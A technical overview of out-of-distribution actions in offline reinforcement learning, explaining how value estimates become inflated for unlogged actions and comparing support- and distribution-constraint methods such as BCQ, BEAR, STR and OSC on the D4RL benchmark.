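# Detecting out-of-distribution actions in offline reinforcement learning

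## Offline reinforcement learning and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act in a series of situations. In the usual, online form, the agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of decisions that people or other programs made earlier, and it acts in the real task only after training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as an example. Clinics would not let a half-trained program try out treatments on patients, but they have records of which treatments physicians chose and how the patients fared.

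To outperform the behavior recorded in its log, an agent has to depart from that behavior somewhere. Sometimes it can do this by recombining logged actions. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the field's standard benchmark, describes how an agent with one logged route from A to B and another from B to C can join them into a route from A to C. Often, though, training also assigns values to actions that nobody took in the situation at hand, and the log has no outcomes to check those values against. These are out-of-distribution actions, and a method has to recognize them before it can handle them.

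### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state s, such as the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot, and picks an action a, such as a torque for each joint. The environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to the next state s'. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

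The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward that follows on average from taking action a in state s and then continuing with some policy. If an agent had the exact Q-function of the best policy, it could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. What it has in practice is a neural network's estimate. For each logged step (s, a, r, s'), training moves the network's output for Q(s,a) towards the Bellman target:

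r + γ max Q(s',a')

The maximum runs over all actions a' that are possible in the next state. Only r is a measurement. The value estimate comes from the network being trained, or usually from a slightly older copy of it. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate is called bootstrapping. If a step earned a reward of 1 and the highest estimate in the next state is 20, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. If the true value is 5, this target is far too high, and the error can't be detected from the formula.

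A computer can compare the values of four or five possible actions, but an exact search for the maximum is generally intractable when actions are continuous, such as torques, as Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by using two networks. The critic is the learned Q-function, and the actor is a policy network trained towards the actions for which the critic's estimates are highest. An action from the actor then replaces the maximizing a' in the target. An error in the critic therefore changes the actor's actions, which are used in the critic's next targets.

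### The log and the policy behind it

An offline dataset is a collection of logged steps (s, a, r, s'). The behavior policy, written β(a|s), is the policy that produced the logged actions. Often no single such policy existed, because several people or programs contributed. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by defining the behavior policy as the distribution of actions given the state in the data. For example, a log from a cautious driver and a reckless one has a well-defined β, though neither driver behaves like it. The contributors may also have used information that the state leaves out, such as which checkpoints they had already passed. β therefore describes the data, but it may be a poor description of how the actions were chosen. β is seldom known and has to be estimated, commonly by training a network to imitate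 the logged actions.

Many older algorithms, called off-policy algorithms, can learn from actions that another policy chose. In principle, making one offline is easy, since it only requires loading the log into memory and setting the number of newly collected steps to zero. But this removes a correction that online learning provides. Suppose a critic estimates the value of a sharp swerve at 50 when the true value is 5. An online agent soon swerves and collects the poor rewards, and the new data lower the estimate. An offline agent cannot swerve during training. If the log contains no swerves either, no measured reward corrects the estimate, so the actor learns to swerve and the inflated value spreads into the targets of earlier states. The error of a value estimate at state-action pairs that the data do not cover is called extrapolation error.

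In the Bellman target, the next state s' comes from the log, but the action a' comes from the actor or from the maximization. Standard training therefore constantly evaluates the critic at unlogged actions but, as Levine and colleagues point out, never at unlogged states.

### Density, support and two ways of leaving the data

Discussions of out-of-distribution (OOD) actions conflate four ideas. A hypothetical junction illustrates the differences. The logged drivers there turned left 90% of the time, turned right 9.9% of the time and reversed 0.1% of the time.

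Density is the value of β(a|s), which for discrete choices like these is a plain probability. Left is about nine times as common as right, so its density is about nine times as high. Support is the set of actions whose density exceeds a small threshold ε. With ε at 1%, the support at this junction includes both left and right, and the difference in their densities is ignored. Kumar and colleagues show why the distinction between density and support matters in practice. If the behavior policy is close to uniform, an agent that must match its densities has to act almost at random, even where the data are good enough to identify the best action. The agent could take that action every time if it only had to stay inside the support.

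Reversing at the junction is an OOD action because the state is familiar but the action lies outside the support at that state. A street that no logged driver ever entered is an OOD state. Under the definition in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an unseen state has empty support, so every action on that street would fall outside it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "OOD action" only for actions in states that occur in the dataset. This usage is more helpful because OOD actions corrupt the value estimates during training, while OOD states cause trouble at deployment, when the agent reaches a place where nothing in its training shaped its behavior.

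An agent that takes an OOD action may well land in an OOD state. It can also reach one without acting unusually. The causes that Mao and colleagues list are chance in the environment, including a starting state missing from the log, and outside disturbances such as wind or human interference. Once the agent is in an OOD state, one mistake can lead to more. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on imitation learning, in which the learner is given the optimal action for every logged state. If it errs at a small rate e on such states, the best possible bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows as H²e. If it can instead get the optimal actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows as He. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the second bound is about one mistake and the first is about 1,000, which is no useful guarantee because there are only 1,000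 steps.

An OOD action is not necessarily a bad one. Reversing may be right when a truck blocks the junction, but the log can't be used to determine this. Ni and colleagues argue that this matters for agents that keep learning after deployment, because if offline training drives the probability of an untested action to nearly zero, it may be hard for the agent to recover that action later, even when experience would have shown it to be good.

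### Why support needs a threshold and a notion of similarity

With few states and few actions, one can estimate β by counting. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard estimate, n(s,a)/n(s), the number of times the action occurs in the state divided by the number of times the state occurs. Its error is at most on the order of |S|/N or 1, whichever is smaller, where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of logged steps. For a thousand states and a million steps, this bound is on the order of 0.001. If states are continuous, |S| is infinite, so the bound stays at 1 however large N is and provides no guarantee.

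Two logged robot states almost never match exactly in every joint angle, so nearly every state appears once, with one action. Estimating probabilities by counting then gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0, even a torque that differs by a millionth. The estimated support therefore contains only the logged actions. To widen it, a method must assume that information about one action or state also applies to similar ones. *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for states by replacing each logged state with a narrow Gaussian distribution around it, on the assumption that nearby states are also physically possible.

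*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how well similarity to logged actions can identify the behavior policy's support. It proves that, with enough samples, the union of fixed-radius balls around the logged actions in a given state matches the true support to within that radius. The theorem assumes that the behavior policy leaves no small region of its support thinly covered. The number of samples required grows at least as fast as one over the radius to the power d, where d is the number of action dimensions. For a robot with eight joints, halving the radius multiplies the requirement by at least 256. All of these samples must come from the same state, but a log with continuous states typically contains only one action per state. Any detector therefore has to pool data from neighboring states, and its results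 depend heavily on which states count as neighboring.

The threshold ε is needed because a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions has a density above zero everywhere, so defining support as "density above zero" would include every possible action. A positive ε excludes the tails. It has no natural value, because density in a continuous space is probability per unit of volume, which changes with the units and the number of dimensions. For example, a policy that is uniform over six motor commands, each between −1 and 1, has a density of 1/64 at every point. Raising ε keeps the agent closer to well-covered actions but risks excluding good ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

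### Three responses to unsupported actions

Policy constraints keep the actor on or near actions that the data support. Value penalties lower the critic's estimates for unsupported actions, so that the actor does not learn to prefer them. In-sample learning computes its targets from logged actions alone, so it never evaluates the critic on any others. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the usual division between the two networks, in which policy constraints act on the actor and conservative value learning modifies the critic.

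### D4RL, the common benchmark

Most of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from the D4RL benchmark, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator in which researchers run the trained agent. Fu and colleagues chose simulation because judging a policy from logged data alone was too unreliable and running every candidate on real equipment is hard to standardize. In the most widely used tasks, the agent must move one of three simulated bodies forward: Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d. Each body comes with several datasets of different quality. In AntMaze, a harder group of tasks, the agent must move a four-legged robot with eight joints through a maze.

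| Dataset | Source of the actions | Logged steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | one policy from a training run that stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | all the policies on the way to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts medium and expert data | 2 million |
| AntMaze | a route planner steering a learned walking policy | 1 million per dataset |

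These logs pose different problems for a detector. Random data cover many actions, few of them good. Medium data cluster around the actions of one mediocre policy. Medium-replay data combine actions from many policies. Medium-expert data combine a good policy with a mediocre one, so their average quality is lower than that of the better half. Fu and colleagues found that, except on Hopper, the algorithms of 2020 mostly did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data, so they gained little from the expert half.

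AntMaze has three maze layouts (umaze, medium and large) and usually comes with six datasets. In the basic umaze dataset, the robot travels from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The "diverse" datasets use random starts and goals, while the "play" datasets use hand-picked ones, which may not include the goal used in the test. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal, so it usually has to stitch together parts of different trajectories. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the planner used to generate the data gives it narrow coverage, and that the logged behavior is poor, with an average score of only 1.0 on umaze-diverse.

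That score is D4RL's normalized score:

100 × (agent's average return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Return here means total reward without discounting. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches the reference expert, which for the three moving bodies is an agent that learned online. An agent that beats the expert scores above 100. As *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, all the datasets for one body share the same two reference returns, so an agent trained on random data and one trained on medium-expert data move equally well if both score 60. The score doesn't show whether an agent stayed inside the support or profited from unlogged actions. In AntMaze the reference returns are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of test runs, usually 100 of them, in which the robot reaches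 its goal.

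## Why values are overestimated for actions missing from the data

A critic network outputs a value for any state and action, even if the log contains nothing like them. Training provides targets only for logged actions, so the estimate for an unlogged action is a side effect of fitting the logged ones. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, traced the resulting error, called extrapolation error, to three sources. The log may contain nothing near the action. In a stochastic environment, each next state may appear in the log more or less often than it really occurs. And because training samples the logged steps uniformly, the critic fits common actions closely but may fit rare ones badly, even if the new policy would choose them often.

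The upward bias comes from how the agent uses the value estimates. These sources of error are no more likely to make an estimate too high than too low.

### From a wrong estimate to an inflated one

Extrapolation error can occur even without a neural network. Suppose an agent keeps its value estimates in a table that starts at 0 everywhere, and every step of the task gives a reward of -1. During training, the entries for logged actions fall below 0 while those for unlogged actions stay at 0, so the agent prefers actions that nobody tried. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that Q-learning from a fixed log finds the best policy for an altered task, in which chance events occur as often as in the log and every unlogged action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry.

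A neural network estimates the values of missing actions by extrapolating from the logged ones. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes much of the overestimation to networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, becoming nearly linear outside the range of their data. Estimates that rise towards the edge of the logged actions keep rising beyond it. In a demonstration, the researchers trained a network on points inside a circle, with target values that increased with distance from the center. The network's outputs were much higher outside the circle than inside it. Layer normalization, which limits the size of the predictions by rescaling the outputs of each hidden layer, reduced this increase but did not eliminate it. The true function also increases outside the circle, so the high outputs there were not necessarily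 wrong, but the network would have produced the same outputs from the same data if the true function had dropped sharply at the edge.

Extrapolation can also underestimate values, for instance where the estimates fall towards the edge of the data and the true values do not. However, the maximum in the Bellman target can select an overestimated action and raise the target, while an underestimated action drops out of the maximum and leaves the target unchanged. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with one logged action and two unlogged ones, where the maximum falls on an unlogged action that the network overestimates. Training an actor against the critic has much the same effect.

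Bootstrapping then raises the estimates for the logged actions that led to this state, even though their rewards are in the log. Gulcehre and colleagues describe a loop that can make this worse. A network's outputs vary smoothly, so raising the estimate for one action tends to raise the estimates for similar actions. These may include the overrated action that caused the increase, in which case the next target is higher still.

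Online agents also overestimate values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the offline problem as the counterpart of the online one, with the added difficulty that the selected action may lie outside the data. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error may even help an online agent, because it encourages exploration. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) points out that an offline agent gets no new data to correct the error.

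### The error recursion

Kumar and colleagues express the spread of errors as a recursion. Let Q* be the exact Q-function of the best policy and Qₖ the estimate after k rounds of training. The total error ζₖ(s,a) is the absolute difference between Qₖ(s,a) and Q*(s,a). The Bellman error δₖ(s,a) is the absolute difference between Qₖ(s,a) and its target, which comes from the previous estimate Qₖ₋₁. If each action leads to one definite next state s', then

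ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max ζₖ₋₁(s',a')

The maximum runs over all actions a' in the next state. With random transitions, the last term also involves an average over next states.

The inequality holds because the distance from Qₖ to Q* is at most the distance from Qₖ to its target, which is δₖ, plus the distance from that target to Q*. Since Q* satisfies its own Bellman equation exactly, the second distance arises only because the target contains Qₖ₋₁ instead of Q*, so it is at most γ times the largest error in the next state.

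If δ stays below some number d for every state and action, the total error eventually stays below d/(1 − γ), or 100d when γ = 0.99. But training directly reduces δ only for logged actions, so Kumar and colleagues expect it to be high for OOD actions. The maximum in the recursion includes those actions, so a large error at one unlogged action can loosen the bound for every logged action that leads to the state where it is available. The errors push values upward because the maximum picks the highest estimate, while the recursion limits only the size of the error.

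### An example with ten unlogged actions

If every reward in a task is 0, every action is truly worth 0. Suppose each next state offers ten unlogged actions, and the critic's estimates for them have independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With γ = 0.99, a target that uses the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.52.

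Now suppose that the network passes this bias on to the unlogged actions one state earlier, where new errors of the same kind come on top. The next target is too high by 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54), or about 3.03. The bias reaches about 15 after 10 backups and 97 after 100, and it settles near

0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01 ≈ 152

in a task where nothing is worth anything.

The calculation uses a noise model that Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, take from a 1993 analysis by Thrun and Schwartz. It makes several simplifying assumptions:

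- All ten actions have the same true value, which is the case with the greatest expected overestimation. If the state also offered an action with an accurately known value of 3, the expected excess in a single backup would fall from 1.54 to about 0.004.
- The errors are independent. A real network makes similar errors for similar actions, and if all ten shared one error, the maximum would add no bias on average.
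- New errors of the same size appear at every backup, the episode never ends, and the network passes on the whole bias.

The size of the errors matters more than the number of actions. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the final bias to about 305, while going from 10 actions to 100 raises it only to about 248. Beeson and colleagues assume that errors are larger for OOD actions. If they are, those actions account for most of the overestimation.

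The bias in this example levels off, but in practice value estimates sometimes diverge, which can happen when the errors grow with the estimates. Suppose the highest-rated unlogged action always has an estimate 2% above the logged values. Each backup then multiplies the values by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so 1,000 backups multiply them by roughly 17,000. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that gradient descent can diverge to infinity in this kind of loop. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, also warns that bias in the target can grow exponentially along the horizon.

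### Three logs for one simulated robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with DDPG, a standard off-policy actor-critic algorithm, on the one-legged Hopper robot. In each of three experiments, a second DDPG agent learned only from data that a first agent had collected:

- **Final buffer:** The first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise, N(0, 0.5), added to its actions. The second then learned from all the stored steps, which covered a wide range of states and actions.
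- **Concurrent:** Both agents trained at the same time on the same growing store of data, but only the first acted in the simulator. The noise was lighter, N(0, 0.1).
- **Imitation:** A fully trained agent collected a million steps of expert behavior, and the second agent learned from those.

To check the critic, the researchers took 100 logged state-action pairs, ran the second agent's current policy from each to the end of the episode, and added up the discounted rewards. These returns estimate the values the critic should have predicted.

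In all three experiments, the second agent performed much worse than the first, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged from the measured returns. The imitation agent had only good behavior to learn from, yet it quickly moved to non-expert actions that its critic overrated. The log contained no such actions, so the critic had no evidence of how badly they would turn out. The final-buffer result suggests that variety alone is not a reliable safeguard, since a million steps with heavy noise did not give the critic enough coverage.

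The concurrent experiment is the most informative, because the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset. They differed in their initial weights, and only one of them controlled the robot. The first agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the second agent performed worse in all five trials. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney repeated this comparison on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and found that the passive learner generally did worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. On a set of four games, letting the passive agent collect 10–20% of its training data itself narrowed the gap considerably, and letting it collect 50% closed the gap. This supports the view that the missing correction is a large part of the problem.

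### Why more expert data did not help

More data of the same kind normally reduces overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its sample and so does well in training but badly in use. Adding data did not correct the value estimates when Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another standard off-policy algorithm, on expert data for the two-legged HalfCheetah. The agent's returns were negative, while its value estimates were so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms. According to a summary on AIhub, a website about AI research, the datasets included one of 10,000 samples and one of 100,000, and no run succeeded.

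Extra expert data add examples of expert actions, which the critic already estimates fairly well, but little evidence about the actions that experts avoid. A critic could therefore do well on an ordinary test for overfitting, which measures its error on held-out steps from the same log, and still be badly wrong about the actions its actor prefers. The problem partly resembles overfitting, though. Ostrovski and colleagues found that extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, and they compare the process to a network exploiting gaps in its data.

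However, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary off-policy learning often did well on logs from a policy that chose every action with equal probability. They explain that no action is OOD under such a policy. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly found that DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 random steps.

Expert and random logs differ in their states and rewards as well as their actions, so this contrast alone can't establish that action coverage matters. Ostrovski and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of action coverage by varying how often the active agent took a random action. With more random actions in the data, the passive agent reached a larger fraction of the active agent's score. They also tried making the game itself random, so that it sometimes repeated the previous action instead of taking the chosen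 one. This added chance without adding new kinds of actions, and it made no substantial difference.

### Bootstrapping and missing actions as separate causes

Bootstrapping can accumulate errors even when no action is missing from the data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. The data covered all states and actions uniformly. The paper compares a critic that bootstraps after every step with one that adds up 64 measured rewards before bootstrapping. Both matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

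Using more measured rewards per target introduces error when the logged behavior is poor, because the target includes the consequences of bad logged actions. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that each suboptimal action in the steps a target covers adds a systematic bias. On the combination lock task, multi-step targets failed when the dataset contained corrupted behavior.

Missing actions can make an agent fail even without bootstrapping. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the same targets as the active one, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They also copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's data. They tried both SARSA, whose targets use the next logged action instead of the maximum, and regression on the observed returns,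 which involves no bootstrapping. The copy's estimates were accurate for typical actions but wrong, and occasionally too high, for unusual ones. When it acted on those estimates, its performance collapsed. They conclude that extrapolation from data with poor coverage causes the failure and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

A two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how an action missing from the data can be overestimated. An agent can go to state A or state B at each step, and it earns a reward of 1 only for going from A to B. The best policy alternates between them, and the log contains one step in each direction. Because each action appears only once in the log, the estimator assigns it the same value in both states. With γ = 0.99, "go to B" gets a value of 50.25 and "go to A" gets 49.75. Both values are correct for the logged steps, but in state B, "go to B" is unlogged and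 worth at most 49.25. The agent overrates it by at least 1, chooses it over the correct action, and stays in B forever without earning another reward.

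## Restricting the policy to actions the data support

The agent in the two-state example fails because, in state B, it can choose "go to B", an action the log never records there. One remedy is to take the maximum in the Bellman target only over actions logged in the state in question. In state B this leaves only "go to A", so the agent correctly alternates between the states. Fujimoto and colleagues call this rule batch-constrained Q-learning. It is of little use when states are continuous, because the log then usually contains only one action per state, and the agent can only copy it. Practical methods therefore need a substitute for the list of logged actions, and most of those described here find one without scoring how unfamiliar each action is.

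### BCQ: generating plausible actions and choosing among them

Fujimoto and colleagues' deep-learning version, BCQ, trains a conditional variational autoencoder to generate actions like the logged ones. The encoder takes a logged state and action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, from which the program draws a short vector z. The decoder takes the state and z and reconstructs the action. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the encoder's Gaussians close to a standard normal distribution. After training, the program can draw z from the standard normal and decode it into a plausible action for any state. Fujimoto and colleagues clip z to between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep the generated actions close to the logged ones.

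BCQ then chooses an action in three steps:

1. The generator proposes n actions. Fujimoto and colleagues use n = 10.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ in every dimension, in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimate.

BCQ uses the same steps to choose the next action when computing the critic's targets. For these targets, it uses two critics and values each candidate at 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one. If the critics output 20 and 30, the candidate's value is 22.5. This weighting favors actions on which the critics agree.

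With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the log. As n grows without limit and Φ approaches the full range of possible actions, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. Between these extremes, n works somewhat like a support threshold, because an action with probability p appears among n proposals with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the junction described earlier, ten proposals from a perfect generator would include a right turn (9.9% of the log) about 65% of the time and reversing (0.1%) about 1% of the time. A thousand proposals would include reversing 63% of the time. Setting Φ above zero lets BCQ choose actions that the generator did not propose, including some outside the support. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, the agent's returns fell and its value estimates became less stable.

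BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in all three experiments in which DDPG had failed. It also did so in a fourth, where an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the pure expert data. With slightly different settings, however, some of BCQ's HalfCheetah runs became unstable after 750,000 or more updates, possibly because the generator had begun to propose actions unlike those in the data.

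### Support constraints and distribution constraints

Kumar and colleagues object that BCQ still ties the agent to the densities of the behavior policy. For example, if Φ = 0, an agent that takes the best of n proposals can choose an action at most n times as often as the generator proposes it. If the behavior policy is uniform over a robot's motor commands, the best of ten proposals is only the best of ten random actions. But if half the logged actions come from an expert, ten proposals will almost always include an expert action.

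Benchmark scores fit this account. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports BCQ scores that total 280 on the three medium-expert locomotion datasets, compared with 215 for imitation. On the three medium datasets, each of which comes from a single policy, the totals are 176 and 171.

Explicit distribution constraints have the same problem in a stronger form. Many limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) over the agent's own actions. Suppose the behavior policy chooses each of ten actions 10% of the time. An agent that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent can take the best action only about 26% of the time. If success requires that action 20 times in a row, the agent succeeds about twice in a trillion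 attempts. A support constraint with a threshold of 5% allows all ten actions, so the agent can take the best one every time.

Levine and colleagues give a similar example, in which the behavior policy usually moves left along a line and so rarely reaches the goal. The agent can find the best policy under a support constraint but not under a distribution constraint.

The critic has more data on common actions, which is a reason to keep the policy close to the behavior policy's densities. Kumar and colleagues reply that a large network should fit the whole support reasonably well, so the error depends mainly on whether an action is in the support and less on how common it is. This is plausible for an action that makes up 10% of a large log, but much less so for one that appears only once or twice.

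### BEAR: comparing small samples of actions

To apply a support constraint, Kumar and colleagues developed BEAR, short for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction. BEAR compares a few actions from the behavior policy, x₁ to xₙ, with a few from the actor, y₁ to yₘ. Its measure is the sampled maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′)

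Each sum runs over all pairs. The kernel k is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as the distance between two actions grows. The first and last terms are large when the actions within each group are close together, and the middle term is large when the two groups are close to each other. If the groups coincide, the MMD is 0.

The actor maximizes the critic's estimate while keeping the average maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its actions and the behavior policy's at or below 0.05. During training, the weight on this constraint rises while the average MMD is above 0.05 and falls otherwise. Kumar and colleagues fit a Gaussian model of the behavior policy and use samples from it to compute the MMD. When the agent acts, it draws several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest critic estimate.

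With unlimited samples, the MMD reaches 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so it would act as a distribution constraint. Kumar and colleagues therefore use small samples, which contain little information about a distribution's shape but can still show that the actor is choosing actions in a different region. In simulations with a one-dimensional Gaussian, they compared samples of up to about ten actions. The MMD between the Gaussian and a uniform distribution over roughly the same range was slightly lower than the MMD between two samples from the Gaussian. The MMD rose when they widened the uniform distribution beyond that range. In this setting, minimizing the MMD encourages the actor to stay within the range without copying the densities.

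The argument does not hold for every behavior policy. In the junction example, four samples from the behavior policy are all left turns about 66% of the time. When they are, and the kernel is 1 for the same turn and 0 for different turns, an agent that always turns right has an MMD² of 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This is the highest possible value, although turning right is well within the support. A wider kernel reduces the penalty, but the penalty still depends on density. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds on BEAR, likewise points out that the justification for treating sampled MMD as a support constraint is largely empirical. It also reports unstable training on some narrower datasets, where BEAR's value estimates diverged from the agent's actual returns.

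Kumar and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that change one component at a time:

- **MMD against KL:** On medium-quality data, the KL constraint did worse on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning, though it learned faster on HalfCheetah. It did well in some other cases, such as expert data.
- **Four samples against ten:** On Hopper and Walker2d, four samples gave consistently better returns than ten, but the difference was not large.

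The second result is consistent with the small-sample argument but is weak evidence for it. The first is harder to interpret because value estimates often diverged under KL. Kumar and colleagues expected KL to be too conservative, which should make the agent copy the data and keep its value estimates stable. Part of MMD's advantage may therefore come from being easier to optimize.

The complete BEAR algorithm clearly outperformed BCQ on medium-quality data, where BCQ often did no better than imitation. BEAR also learned from random data, on which BCQ did poorly, and matched the expert on expert data. Its performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

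### STR: many small steps within the support

Another approach to support constraints starts from weighted imitation. Methods such as AWAC imitate the logged actions but give more weight to those with a high advantage, which is the value of an action minus the policy's average value in that state. In effect, each update multiplies each action's probability under the behavior policy by exp(advantage/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this amounts to a KL constraint, and that a higher λ makes it stricter.

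The multiplier is never zero, so an update changes the probabilities of supported actions but not which actions are supported. Supported trust region optimization (STR) therefore applies the multiplier to the current policy instead of the behavior policy. Suppose 90% of the logged actions are left turns and 10% are right turns, and the multiplier for right is always twice that for left. AWAC starts from the behavior policy at every update, so it never exceeds 18% right turns. STR doubles the odds of a right turn at each update and reaches 99% after ten. Its small updates can add up to a policy whose densities are far from those in the log.

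In practice, errors could still shift probability onto unlogged actions. STR counters this by training only on logged actions, each weighted by π(a|s)/β(a|s). Actions missing from the log never appear in training, even if the policy favors them, so the next update moves probability back to logged actions.

Mao and colleagues prove that, with exact value estimates, every update improves the policy until it is the best one within the support. With approximate values and limited data, they prove a bound on how much any single update can reduce the expected return. They count an action as within the support if β(a|s) > 0, however small the value. The Gaussian policies in their implementation give every action a positive density, so this definition excludes nothing, and the weighted imitation of logged actions restrains the agent instead.

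They also prove that a KL limit of ε caps the improvement over the behavior policy at V√ε / (√2(1 − γ)), where V is an upper bound on the discounted return. A strict enough distribution constraint must therefore limit the agent's improvement. But with γ = 0.99, the cap is below V only if ε is less than 0.0002, so the argument against ordinary distribution constraints depends mainly on examples and experiments.

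In those experiments, STR had the highest total score on 15 locomotion datasets, with 1,162 against 1,041 for the best competitor and 976 for AWAC. On the six AntMaze datasets, STR totaled 430 and AWAC 132. STR also did better than AWAC at every setting of λ that Mao and colleagues tried. With a very loose constraint, however, both methods overestimated values and became unstable on Hopper's medium data, so a support constraint of this kind still needs tuning.

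### A flat penalty outside the support

Gao and colleagues argue that earlier support constraints still favor common actions. Their main example is SPOT, which penalizes an action by the negative logarithm of its estimated density. A supported action with a density of 0.01 therefore receives a larger penalty than one with a density of 0.5, even though both are allowed.

A grid example illustrates the effect. The agent must follow one zigzag path, and the behavior policy takes the correct action less often as it nears the goal. BRAC, a KL-penalized agent from Wu and colleagues' 2019 paper, copied this decline. SPOT chose the correct action where it was fairly common but failed where the wrong action was much more likely.

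Gao and colleagues' alternative, Only Support Constraint (OSC), applies the same penalty λ to every action whose density is below the threshold and none to actions above it. This step function has zero gradient on both sides of the threshold, so gradient descent can't use it, and they replace it with a steep S-shaped curve. Unlike BCQ and BEAR, OSC needs an explicit density estimate, which must be accurate near the threshold because a small error there can switch the penalty on or off. They estimate the density with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into data in many small steps.

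OSC scored 818 in total on nine locomotion datasets, and SPOT scored 773. The difference was smaller on AntMaze, 374 to 360, and SPOT did better on one of the medium mazes. Part of the gain came from the density model, since SPOT's own penalty usually worked better with the diffusion model than with SPOT's usual variational autoencoder. But with the same diffusion model, OSC's penalty beat SPOT's on every locomotion dataset tested. OSC's penalty did poorly on many tasks when combined with the autoencoder. On Walker2d's medium data, a moderate threshold worked best.

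### SPIBB: keeping the old policy where data are scarce

A support constraint either allows or forbids a rare action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced a third option of keeping the action's probability the same as under the behavior policy. SPIBB is for settings where the behavior policy is known and the new policy must not do worse. "Bootstrapping" here refers to falling back on the behavior policy, not to value targets.

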